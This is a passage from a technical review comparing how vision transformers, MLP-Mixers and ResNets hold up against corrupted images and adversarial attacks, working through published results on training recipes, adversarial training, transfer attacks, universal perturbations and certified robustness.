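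It is less clear why SAM helps. Chen and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves around the final weights, using the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. This eigenvalue was 180 for the ResNet, 739 for the ViT and 1,644 for the Mixer, and SAM reduced it to between 21 and 42 for all three. This fits the idea that ViTs and Mixers generalise badly because training leaves them where the loss curves sharply. But strong augmentation raised the ViT's clean accuracy to 79.6%, almost as much as SAM did, while raising its largest eigenvalue to 1,659. The loss became flatter on average under random changes to the weights, so curvature in the sharpest direction can't be the whole explanation.

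RobustART used different optimisers for CNNs and transformers, but the two families can be compared under the same one. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with SGD to 71.5% clean accuracy, or 79.1% when they added SAM.

They also trained the networks on fractions of ImageNet. The ResNet beat ViT-B/16 in clean accuracy by 3.9 points with all the images, 9.3 with half, 15.6 with a quarter and 21.8 with a tenth. A CNN's built-in assumptions about images partly make up for missing data, so they matter less as the training set grows. This helps explain why pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped RobustART's ViT so much and its ResNet so little.

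### What the same changes do to adversarial scores

The full recipe raises the ViT's ImageNet-C score by 11.5 points but lowers its WCAR at the smallest attack budget from 22.3% to 18.7%. Tang and colleagues report that augmentation and pretraining usually reduce WCAR, so techniques that help with fog and blur can make a network slightly easier to attack.

With the full recipe, the ViT's WCAR falls by 16% in relative terms, but the number of photographs it classifies correctly under every attack falls by only 5%, from about 7,420 for the plain ViT to about 7,020. The percentages differ because WCAR is a share of the photographs that the ViT classifies correctly before the attack, and the full recipe raises their number from about 33,300 to about 37,550. Many of the added photographs are probably difficult ones that the ViT gets right by a narrow margin, so a tiny change is enough to cause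 an error.

Even 18.7% is nearly twice the 9.6% of the plainly trained WideResNet-101. With the full recipe, the ViT therefore no longer trails the plain ResNet-50 on natural noise and keeps most of its lead on adversarial noise.

It is easy to read RobustART's ranking as evidence that a network must give up one kind of robustness to gain the other, but a ranking of families can't establish that. Let $N(a,t)$ be the natural-noise score of architecture $a$ under training recipe $t$, and $A(a,t)$ its adversarial score. RobustART's ranking is reversed between the two kinds of noise, which means that for a fixed recipe

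$$N(\text{CNN},t) > N(\text{ViT},t) \quad\text{and}\quad A(\text{CNN},t) < A(\text{ViT},t).$$

A tradeoff inside one model means that a change of recipe from $t$ to $t'$ moves the two scores of the same architecture in opposite directions, for example

$$N(a,t') > N(a,t) \quad\text{and}\quad A(a,t') < A(a,t).$$

A tradeoff within one model and a reversal between model families can each occur without the other. Training ViT-B/16 with the full recipe produces a mild tradeoff, raising its score on ImageNet-C and lowering its score against small attacks. It also brings the ViT level with the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which nearly eliminates the reversal between the families. Someone who picks a ViT because it resists small attacks therefore doesn't have to accept the low score RobustART reports for it on corrupted images.

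### Standard and half adversarial training

Augmentation and pretraining aren't meant to stop attacks, whereas adversarial training is. In its standard form, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of labelled pictures and holds the network's weights fixed.
2. An attack such as PGD searches for a change to each picture, within the budget, that raises the loss as far as possible.
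3. The program updates the weights so that the network gives the attacked pictures their original labels.
4. It repeats the attack on the next batch, because the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the updated network.

With weights $w$ and budget $\epsilon$, the objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The network never trains on an unaltered picture, which often costs it clean accuracy. Half adversarial training gives clean and attacked pictures equal weight:

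$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

Tang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for the standard form. For the half form they used 16/255 in one set of experiments and 0.5/255 in another. Their main results were these:

| Networks | Recipe | Adversarial training | Result |
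|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs | Plain | Standard | Adversarial robustness rises; ImageNet-C and system-noise robustness fall |
| ViTs and Mixers | Plain | Standard | All three kinds of robustness rise |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain | Half | Clean accuracy rises from 66.7% to 70.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full ViT | Half | Clean accuracy falls from 75.1% to 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full ViT | Standard | Training does not converge |

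CNNs show a tradeoff under standard adversarial training. ViTs and Mixers improve on every kind of noise, so Tang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is effective against all of them for these models.

### Does adversarial training always help transformers?

The results for half adversarial training weaken that conclusion. It raised the clean accuracy of a ViT with too little regularisation by 3.3 points and lowered that of a ViT with enough regularisation by 0.4 points. Adversarial examples are altered training pictures, so they act as augmentation and make overfitting harder. Part of the first ViT's gain may therefore come from regularisation that dropout or RandAugment could have provided with less computation. Comparing the two results isolates the effect of the training recipe only if both ViTs were trained with the same attack budget, and the 0.4-point drop is small enough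 to have arisen by chance.

Missing regularisation probably doesn't explain everything, however. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) trained ViTs on both clean and attacked pictures, using perturbations at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks. They applied the same dropout and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, to the clean and attacked versions of each picture. Their method raised the clean accuracy of a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet by 1.82 points, and they report gains of 1.76 to 15.68 points on seven robustness measures. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a version that trains up to 70% faster with a similar gain in accuracy. A ViT with dropout and stochastic depth can therefore benefit from adversarial examples, though the design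 of the attack matters.

For standard adversarial training, Chen and colleagues offer a useful comparison. They trained their networks on attacked pictures only, using one FGSM step from a random starting point and a budget of 2/255. They then tested them with a ten-step PGD attack at the same budget. The figures below are for the ordinary optimiser, without SAM:

| Network | Clean accuracy before and after adversarial training | ImageNet-C before and after | Accuracy under PGD after |
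|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% → 75.5% | 50.0 → 48.5 | 59.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% → 72.8% | 46.6 → 46.4 | 54.3% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% → 62.8% | 33.8 → 33.4 | 42.5% |

The ResNet loses 1.5 points on ImageNet-C, while the ViT and the Mixer barely change. This supports RobustART's finding that adversarial training harms the CNN's natural-noise robustness more than that of the other two, but not its finding that the ViT and the Mixer gain robustness. The studies used different attacks and budgets during training, which could account for the disagreement. RobustART's ViT may also have had more to gain from any extra regularisation, because it started out eight points less accurate on clean images.

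After this training, the CNN also resists PGD best and the Mixer worst, so the families rank differently on adversarial noise than they do in RobustART's results for ordinarily trained networks. Adding SAM to adversarial training changes the order again, with accuracy under PGD of 62.0% for ViT-B/16, 61.0% for ResNet-152 and 59.8% for Mixer-B/16. The Mixer gains 17.3 points from the optimiser alone, and the gap between the best and worst of the three networks shrinks from 16.7 points to 2.2.

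Adversarial training of a ViT also seems sensitive to its other settings, since it failed to converge under RobustART's full recipe. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that it required pretraining and the SGD optimiser, even though AdamW is usually preferred for ordinary ViT training.

Whether adversarial training lowers CNNs' natural-noise robustness also depends on the method. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained CNNs on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures, much as in half adversarial training. With a budget of 4/255, this lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points. They suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance over a batch of pictures. Clean and attacked pictures produce different means and variances, so a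 single estimate for the mixture suits neither.

AdvProp keeps one set of normalisation statistics and parameters for clean pictures and another for attacked ones, but uses the same weights for both everywhere else. At test time the network uses only the clean-picture statistics and parameters. With this change ResNet-50 gained 0.4 points instead of losing 3.2. A standard ViT uses layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each token, so attacked pictures can't distort the statistics of clean ones in the same batch. This may be one reason why ViTs work better with mixed training, and it has little to do with attention.

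Xie and colleagues also found gains on corrupted pictures. AdvProp lowered the mCE of EfficientNet-B7, a large CNN, from 59.4 to 52.9, and even mixing clean and adversarial pictures with shared normalisation lowered it to 56.0. These networks had trained with AutoAugment, a strong set of learned distortions, so the adversarial examples didn't just make up for missing augmentation. The results show that training on adversarial examples can make a CNN better at handling natural corruptions. But AdvProp is designed for accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures, not for defence against attacks, so it doesn't prove that a CNN can avoid the tradeoff that RobustART found.

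## Attacks on publicly released ViTs, Mixers and ResNets

Tang and colleagues trained every network themselves, with a plain recipe that suited ViTs and Mixers badly. Other researchers attacked the trained networks that developers had released. Developers usually train their own designs well, so the released networks give a better idea of what each design can do. But these networks differ in training recipe, pretraining data and size as well as architecture.

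Benz and colleagues attacked publicly released ViTs, Mixers and ResNets in 2021. Their main ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but their Mixers and standard ResNets were not. To check the effect of data, they added ViTs without this pretraining and ResNets pretrained on far more data, 940 million public images with hashtags. *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, an earlier workshop version of the work, describes the test set as 1,000 images in 430 classes. The images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

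### PGD and the choice of images to count

With a budget of 0.3/255, PGD succeeded on 63.6% of the images for ViT-B/16, 63.4% for Mixer-B/16 and 86.3% for ResNet-50. At 1/255, the success rates were 97.5%, 96.2% and 99.5%. The ViT and the Mixer are much more robust than the ResNet only at budgets below 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

At the smallest budget, 0.1/255, the larger Mixer-L/16 looks weaker than ResNet-50, with a success rate of 41.1% against 35.8%. Benz and colleagues took this as a sign that the ranking reverses for very small changes. But their success rate includes images that the network got wrong before the attack, and Mixer-L/16 gets only 80.0% of the unattacked images right, against 93.0% for ResNet-50. PGD pushes an image away from its true label, so it is reasonable to assume that wrong images stay wrong. Among the images that each network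 first classified correctly, the share that survives is then

$$\frac{100-41.1}{80.0} = \frac{58.9}{80.0} \approx 74\% \text{ for Mixer-L/16}, \qquad \frac{100-35.8}{93.0} = \frac{64.2}{93.0} \approx 69\% \text{ for ResNet-50}.$$

The same correction gives these figures for the other networks:

| Network | Extra pretraining images | Correct before the attack | Survive at 0.1/255 | Survive at 0.3/255 | Survive at 1/255 |
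|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 90.7% | 85% | 40% | 2.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 85.6% | 83% | 37% | 3.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | None | 86.2% | 82% | 42% | 4.4% |
| Mixer-L/16 | None | 80.0% | 74% | 41% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 93.0% | 69% | 15% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 96.3% | 63% | 10% | 1.7% |

Like RobustART's adversarial scores, the corrected figures may overstate the robustness of a network with lower clean accuracy. The Mixer's five-point lead at 0.1/255 is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust, though it removes the evidence that it is less robust. The gap at 0.3/255 is much too wide to explain this way. Pretraining doesn't explain it either, because the ViT without extra data stays far ahead of the ResNet with 940 million extra images.

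The advantage also holds for almost all classes. Benz and colleagues repeated the attack at 0.3/255 on the ImageNet validation set, with 50 images per class, and found the ViTs and Mixers more robust than the ResNets in at least 945 of the 1,000 classes. Robustness varies widely between classes within a single network. Against ViT-L/16, the large ViT, the attack succeeded on every image of the class "screen" and on none of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid.

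The Mixers' lead is much smaller when the attacker minimises the ℓ2 length of the change. Benz and colleagues ran C&W and DeepFool, and the lower of the two average lengths is the better estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This lower average is 0.425 for ViT-B/16, 0.339 for Mixer-B/16, 0.297 for Mixer-L/16 and 0.287 for ResNet-50. The ViT still has a clear lead, but Mixer-L/16 is practically level with the ResNet.

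### AutoAttack on a wider set of networks

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, also tested released weights, and they used AutoAttack as well as PGD. Their final version, from 2022, includes ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows larger filters, a patch-like first layer and other features from transformers. It also includes SE-ResNet-50, a ResNet that reweights its channels for each image. The scores below are accuracies on 1,000 test images at a budget of 0.001, or about 0.26/255:

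| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% |
| DeiT-B/16, distilled | 81.8% | 55.6% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k pretraining | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
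| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more robust than both CNNs and Mixers. Most of the ViTs do score highest, but four networks with nearly the same ViT-B/16 design range from 20.4% to 59.8% under AutoAttack. DeiT-B/16 without distillation scores slightly below SE-ResNet-50, a CNN. Its score doubles with distillation, in which the network also learns from a CNN's predictions. Training can therefore affect robustness as much as the choice between a typical ViT and a typical ResNet.

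The choice of attack matters most for the newer designs. ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S look about as robust as Mixer-B/16 under PGD, but their robustness collapses under AutoAttack. Shao and colleagues argue that transformer-like features have helped CNNs catch up in robustness. Their PGD results support this, but under AutoAttack ConvNeXt-S scores below the 16.7% reached by VGG16, a much older and simpler CNN.

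Pretraining on clean images showed no benefit in these tests. Two CNNs trained on roughly 100 million and 940 million extra images had 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-50 without extra data. The most robust ViT was trained on ImageNet alone, with the sharpness-aware optimiser that Chen and colleagues had used to raise its accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

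Shao and colleagues also checked whether PGD had stopped too early on the ViTs. As they added steps, the loss of ViT-S/16, a smaller ViT, levelled off well below that of ResNet-18, so too few steps don't explain the ViTs' lead. That lead does depend on how the image is changed. Under ADef, which bends the image slightly instead of altering individual colour values, ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy, ResNet-18 11.8% and VGG16 10.8%, and differences this small could easily be chance.

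### Two studies that seem to disagree

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, concluded that ViTs are just as vulnerable as CNNs when the attacker has the weights. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.062 (about 16/255), PGD, C&W and two other iterative attacks reduced the accuracy of every ViT, standard ResNet and Big Transfer model (BiT, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k) they tested to 0%.

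This doesn't contradict the results of Benz and colleagues, because the budget is more than 50 times as large as 0.3/255. Every network scores zero, so the experiment can't rank them, but it does show that a ViT with ordinary training would not survive a serious attack. Mahmood and colleagues' FGSM results also show how weak attacks can mislead. FGSM left the largest BiT with 60.9% accuracy and the best ViT with 29.8%, so a study that used only FGSM would have ranked a CNN first.

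In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim (2024) compared released CNNs and transformers over a wide range of attack strengths instead of at a single budget. Kim measured strength by an image-quality score, which puts attacks on different image components on a common scale.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) fits less well with a clear ViT lead. It used 1,000 images that all its networks had classified correctly, so errors made without an attack don't affect the comparison. With PGD at 1/255, ResNet-50 was more robust than ViT-B/16 and about as robust as ViT-L/16, while the smaller ViT-S/16 did best. At 4/255, all ten networks misclassified between 98.4% and 100% of the images.

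Two differences from Benz and colleagues could explain why the ResNet did better at 1/255. Aldahdooh and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 79.0%, about three points higher, so it came from a different training run. Their attack was also weaker. It took ten steps, compared with Benz and colleagues' 20, and each step was one tenth of the budget, so a colour value reached the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. It isn't clear which difference matters more without a test that changes each separately.

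Aldahdooh and colleagues still conclude that ViTs, or hybrids of ViTs with more local processing, are more robust than CNNs overall. Their ℓ2 PGD attack supports this, since it succeeded less often on ViTs than on ResNet-50 and least often on the hybrids. They also argue from the perturbations against transformers, which were often more visible or spread over more image frequencies. This evidence is indirect, because an attack can succeed even when its perturbation is easy to see.

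Their most practical result favours CNNs. They attacked images at 4/255 and then compressed them as JPEGs, which removes much of the fine detail in a perturbation. Compression cut ResNet-50's error rate from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. ResNeXt-50 had the lowest error rate after compression, at 22.5%, followed closely by T2T-ViT-24 at 23.9%. T2T-ViT-24 is a hybrid that merges neighbouring patches before the transformer layers. A ResNet would therefore be much safer than a plain ViT in a service that recompresses uploads, if the attacker hadn't planned for compression.

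An attacker who expects such processing can average the gradient over the transformations that the service might apply. Under this attack, the error rates after compression were 85.4% for ResNet-50, 94.8% for ViT-B/16 and 70.1% for T2T-ViT-24. ResNet-50 still has a lower error rate than ViT-B/16, but compression no longer protects either model well.

### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks, because it gives a lower limit on robustness that holds for every attack within a certain distance. Shao and colleagues used denoised randomised smoothing, which works as follows:

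1. The system makes many copies of a picture and adds random Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ on a colour scale from 0 to 1.
2. A denoising network, trained separately for each classifier, cleans up the copies.
3. The classifier labels every copy, and the system returns the most common label.

If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

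$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. The system has to estimate these probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

At a radius of 0.5, Shao and colleagues certified 44.8% of the images for DeiT-S/16, 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. No future attack can reverse this order for the smoothed systems, but the certificates don't cover the networks without smoothing. The certified percentages also partly reflect accuracy on denoised images rather than resistance to attack. With noise and denoising but no attack, ViT-S/16 was 64.8% accurate and ResNet-50 47.8%. ViT-S/16's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 17 points without an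 attack to 13 at a radius of 0.5, so it comes mainly from classifying denoised images better.

### Attackers without access to the weights

Benz and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label, on 100 images. The changes it needed had an average ℓ2 length of 7.41 for ViT-L/16, 3.98 for ViT-B/16, 1.97 for Mixer-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. However, C&W had found adversarial examples for ViT-L/16 at an average length of only 0.459. The Boundary Attack's changes were 16 times as long as C&W's for that network and about five times as long for ResNet-50. ViT-L/16 therefore has adversarial examples close to the original images, but they are hard to find from labels alone. This difficulty still helps against an attacker with limited access, at least until someone develops a better search method.

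A second black-box attack, Bandits, could make up to 10,000 queries per image and add a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 5. It succeeded about equally often against ViT-B/16 (91 of 100 images) and ResNet-50 (94), but needed an average of 1,307 queries for the ViT and 743 for the ResNet. It succeeded on only 41 images against Mixer-B/16 but on 87 against Mixer-L/16. Benz and colleagues don't explain this gap, which makes the result for Mixers hard to interpret.

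For their transfer attacks, Benz and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and seven steps of an iterated version of FGSM. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified:

| Source of the attack | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: Mixer-B/16 | Target: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.3 | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 48.8 | 31.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 | 100 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 100 |

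Attacks crafted on the ResNet raise the ViT's error rate by only 8.4 points, while attacks crafted on the ViT raise the ResNet's by 24.7. Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry between ViTs and CNNs with single-step attacks. Attacks transfer much better within a model family. For example, attacks crafted on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-50 on 81.6% of the images.

Training also affects how well attacks transfer. When Benz and colleagues replaced the standard ResNet-50 with the one trained on 940 million extra images, attacks from ViT-B/16 raised its error rate by 16.8 points instead of 24.7. Mahmood and colleagues counted only images that both networks had classified correctly and reported the most successful of three attacks for each pair. Their standard ResNet-50 was fooled on 44.0% of the images by attacks from ViT-B/16, but on only 24.7% by attacks from a 50-layer BiT. The BiT is itself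 a ResNet, so networks with the same architecture don't necessarily share weaknesses.

Mahmood and colleagues tried to use poor transfer as a defence, with a system that chooses at random between a ViT and a BiT for each picture. An attack that always fools the ViT and fools the BiT 26.3% of the time would succeed on about 63% of attempts. They then designed an attack for this system that combines the gradients of both networks and weights the ViT's gradient by its attention. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, so the system offers little protection once the attacker has the weights. Against a black-box attack with 10,000 queries per picture, the system raised accuracy by 32.1 points. Some of this gain may come from the random choice, because the attacker can get different answers to the same query.

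Poor transfer may also be due to a weak attack. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses the class token after every layer of a ViT, as if each layer were a separate classifier. The resulting perturbations transfer well to other types of network and to other vision tasks, which suggests that earlier tests underestimated how well attacks built on a ViT can transfer.

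Others have since written attacks for particular architectures. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) cites several for ViTs, including Patch-Fool (2022) and a 2023 attack that works on token gradients. *Maxwell's Demon in MLP-Mixer* introduces a transfer attack for Mixers. An attack that exploits the network's structure may find errors that PGD and AutoAttack miss.

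### Universal perturbations and the Mixers

Benz and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, one pattern for every picture, on each of eight networks. They used a budget of 10/255 and tried each pattern on all eight. These are the percentages of misclassified images for three of the networks:

| Source of the pattern | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: Mixer-B/16 | Target: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
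| No pattern | 9.3 | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 37.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16.6 | 98.6 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

Both Mixers misclassified over 95% of the images with a pattern from any of the eight networks. If the result is correct, an attacker could defeat a Mixer with one fixed pattern, without knowing anything about its weights.

The result is strange, however, because Mixer-B/16 misclassified only 28.4% of the images when the attacker used ResNet-50 to compute a separate change for each image, with the larger budget of 16/255. A single pattern for all images, with a smaller budget, caused more than three times as many errors. A change tailored to the ResNet may exploit details that only the ResNet responds to, while a universal pattern needs a strong structure of its own, which could explain the gap. But patterns from the six networks that aren't Mixers all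 gave error rates between 95.3% and 95.7% on Mixer-B/16, so the content of the pattern hardly seems to matter.

The obvious control is to add a random pattern of the same strength. If that also caused a 95% error rate, the cause would be the Mixers' sensitivity to any strong pattern, or an experimental fault such as wrongly scaled inputs, rather than a special weakness to adversarial patterns. Benz and colleagues report no such control and say they have no clear explanation for the result.

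Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary noise isn't enough to produce this result. Mixer-B/16 correctly classifies 47% of ImageNet-C, which includes several kinds of random noise. Benz and colleagues also report that the ViTs' advantage is smaller on Gaussian noise than on snow or zoom blur, which would be unlikely if Gaussian noise severely reduced the Mixers' accuracy. A Mixer applies the same token-mixing weights to every image, so a fixed pattern might disrupt it in the same way each time, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. Cagatan (2025) includes universal perturbations in a newer comparison of ResNets and ViTs pretrained without labels, which leaves the question about Mixers open. Until someone repeats the test with a random pattern, the result justifies caution with Mixers but doesn't establish a property of the design.

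### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

Benz and colleagues also tested the released weights on ImageNet-C. Their accuracies contradict RobustART's claim that CNNs cope best with natural noise:

| Network | *RobustART*, plain recipe | Benz and colleagues, released weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 39.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 58.85 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 26.6 | 47.00 |

The ResNet's score is nearly the same in the two studies, while the ViT gains almost 29 points and the Mixer 20. Under the plain recipe, the ResNet already performed close to its usual level, but the ViT and Mixer performed far below theirs.

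Extra data may explain much of the ViT's gain, but the Mixer was trained without any. Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 have almost the same clean accuracy (76.47% and 76.13%), yet the Mixer scores nearly eight points higher on corrupted images. Mixer-L/16 also scores slightly higher than the ResNet on ImageNet-C, at 40.47, although its clean accuracy is more than four points lower. Because these networks also differ in size and training recipe, the Mixer's lead can't be attributed to its architecture.

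The amount of extra data doesn't explain all of the ViT's lead either. The ResNet-50 trained on 940 million extra images, about 67 times as many as ViT-B/16 had, matches the ViT on clean images (81.18% against 81.43%) but scores 52.03 on ImageNet-C, almost seven points lower. The ViT's larger size, training recipe or architecture could each be responsible. This ResNet still beats the standard ResNet-50 by nearly 13 points on corrupted images, ten times the gain Tang and colleagues measured from pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k. CNNs can therefore also benefit greatly from pretraining, depending on the data and the method.

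## A matched pair, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, that gives the opposite result

Released networks differ in size and training as well as architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate it by comparing two networks of nearly equal size and clean accuracy, a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT. They concluded that transformers are no more robust than CNNs to attacks, but much more robust to corrupted and unusual images. RobustART's ranking instead puts transformers ahead on attacks and CNNs ahead on natural noise.

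### The two networks and their training

ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and DeiT-S about 22 million. Bai and colleagues trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the models reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%, respectively. They are so close in size and clean accuracy that neither factor can explain much of any difference in their robustness.

The training recipes differed at first. ResNet-50 trained with SGD and a learning rate of 0.1 that fell tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90. Its only regularisation was weight decay, which keeps the weights small. DeiT-S trained with AdamW, a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, and images augmented with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix.

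DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs and also uses random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation. Bai and colleagues left out these three techniques to avoid regularising the network too heavily in a short run. They then changed the ResNet's training recipe step by step towards DeiT's to see how much of each difference in robustness remained.

### Attacks before and after adversarial training

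Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 had 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S 22.1% on the 50,000 validation photographs under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about 0.26/255. Both fell to zero at 4/255. The transformer therefore leads slightly against tiny attacks, as it does in RobustART. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether a better ResNet recipe would remove this 4.3-point lead. They base their claim that transformers are no more robust to small perturbations on the adversarially trained networks.

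Adversarial training with a single PGD step and a budget of 4/255 worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which kept only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. The paper attributes the failure to excessive regularisation. RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix had already made the training images difficult, and adding adversarial perturbations made them too difficult to learn from.

Bai and colleagues solved this by starting with weak augmentation and strengthening it over the first ten epochs, which raised the accuracy of DeiT-S to about 44% under the same attack. The same problem may explain why RobustART's ViT-B/16 failed to converge when Tang and colleagues combined adversarial training with the full ViT recipe.

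DeiT-S also trained stably with the ResNet's recipe, but the results were worse. Clean accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. The ResNet did no better with the transformer's recipe. Its adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. Each network therefore kept most of its own recipe for the main comparison, in which all attacks had a budget of 4/255:

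| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With its usual activation function, ReLU, the ResNet scores 9.1 points below DeiT-S under AutoAttack. With GELU, which DeiT-S uses, the two differ by only 0.01 points, or five photographs out of 50,000. Such a close match is partly luck, since chance could easily separate two equally robust networks by a few tenths of a point, but the two are also within 0.1 points of each other under the PGD attacks.

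### Why the activation function matters

An activation function transforms each number inside the network between one layer of weights and the next. For an input $z$, with $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function,

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z), \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z).$$

The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a tiny change to the picture moves $z$ from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of GELU rises only from about 0.42 to 0.58 over the same interval.

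Adversarial training uses these slopes to compute both the attack and the weight updates. A single-step attack may miss damaging changes if the gradient jumps near its starting point. Bai and colleagues attribute ReLU's poor results to this lack of smoothness. Their PGD results fit this explanation. When the attack goes from five steps to 100, the ReLU network loses 6.4 points and the GELU network loses only 3.7, which suggests that attacks on the ReLU network need more steps to find damaging changes.

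"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" describes the switch to GELU as the CNN adopting a transformer's training recipe. But an activation function is part of the network and remains in use after training. The parts of DeiT's recipe that only affect training, its optimiser and augmentation, didn't improve the ResNet's adversarial training. The result better supports the claim that a CNN without attention can match this transformer after one small change to its design.

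The missing control is a DeiT-S with ReLU. If that model also lost about nine points, the activation function could account for the whole gap. If it lost little, something else in DeiT-S would be preventing the problem that GELU solved for the ResNet.

### Texture patches

Bai and colleagues also used the Texture Patch Attack, which covers small areas of a picture instead of changing every pixel slightly. It pastes on patches with textures from a prepared collection and searches for a pattern that makes the network fail. Their main test used four patches covering at most 10% of the picture, which is enough for four squares about 35 pixels wide on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The patches are easy to see but leave most of the subject visible.

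Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy under this attack and DeiT-S 47.7%. The training images offer an obvious explanation for the 28-point gap. Thanks to CutMix, DeiT-S had already learned to classify pictures with foreign rectangles in them, and the ResNet hadn't. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the ResNet with each combination of the three augmentations:

| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
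|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| Mixup | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

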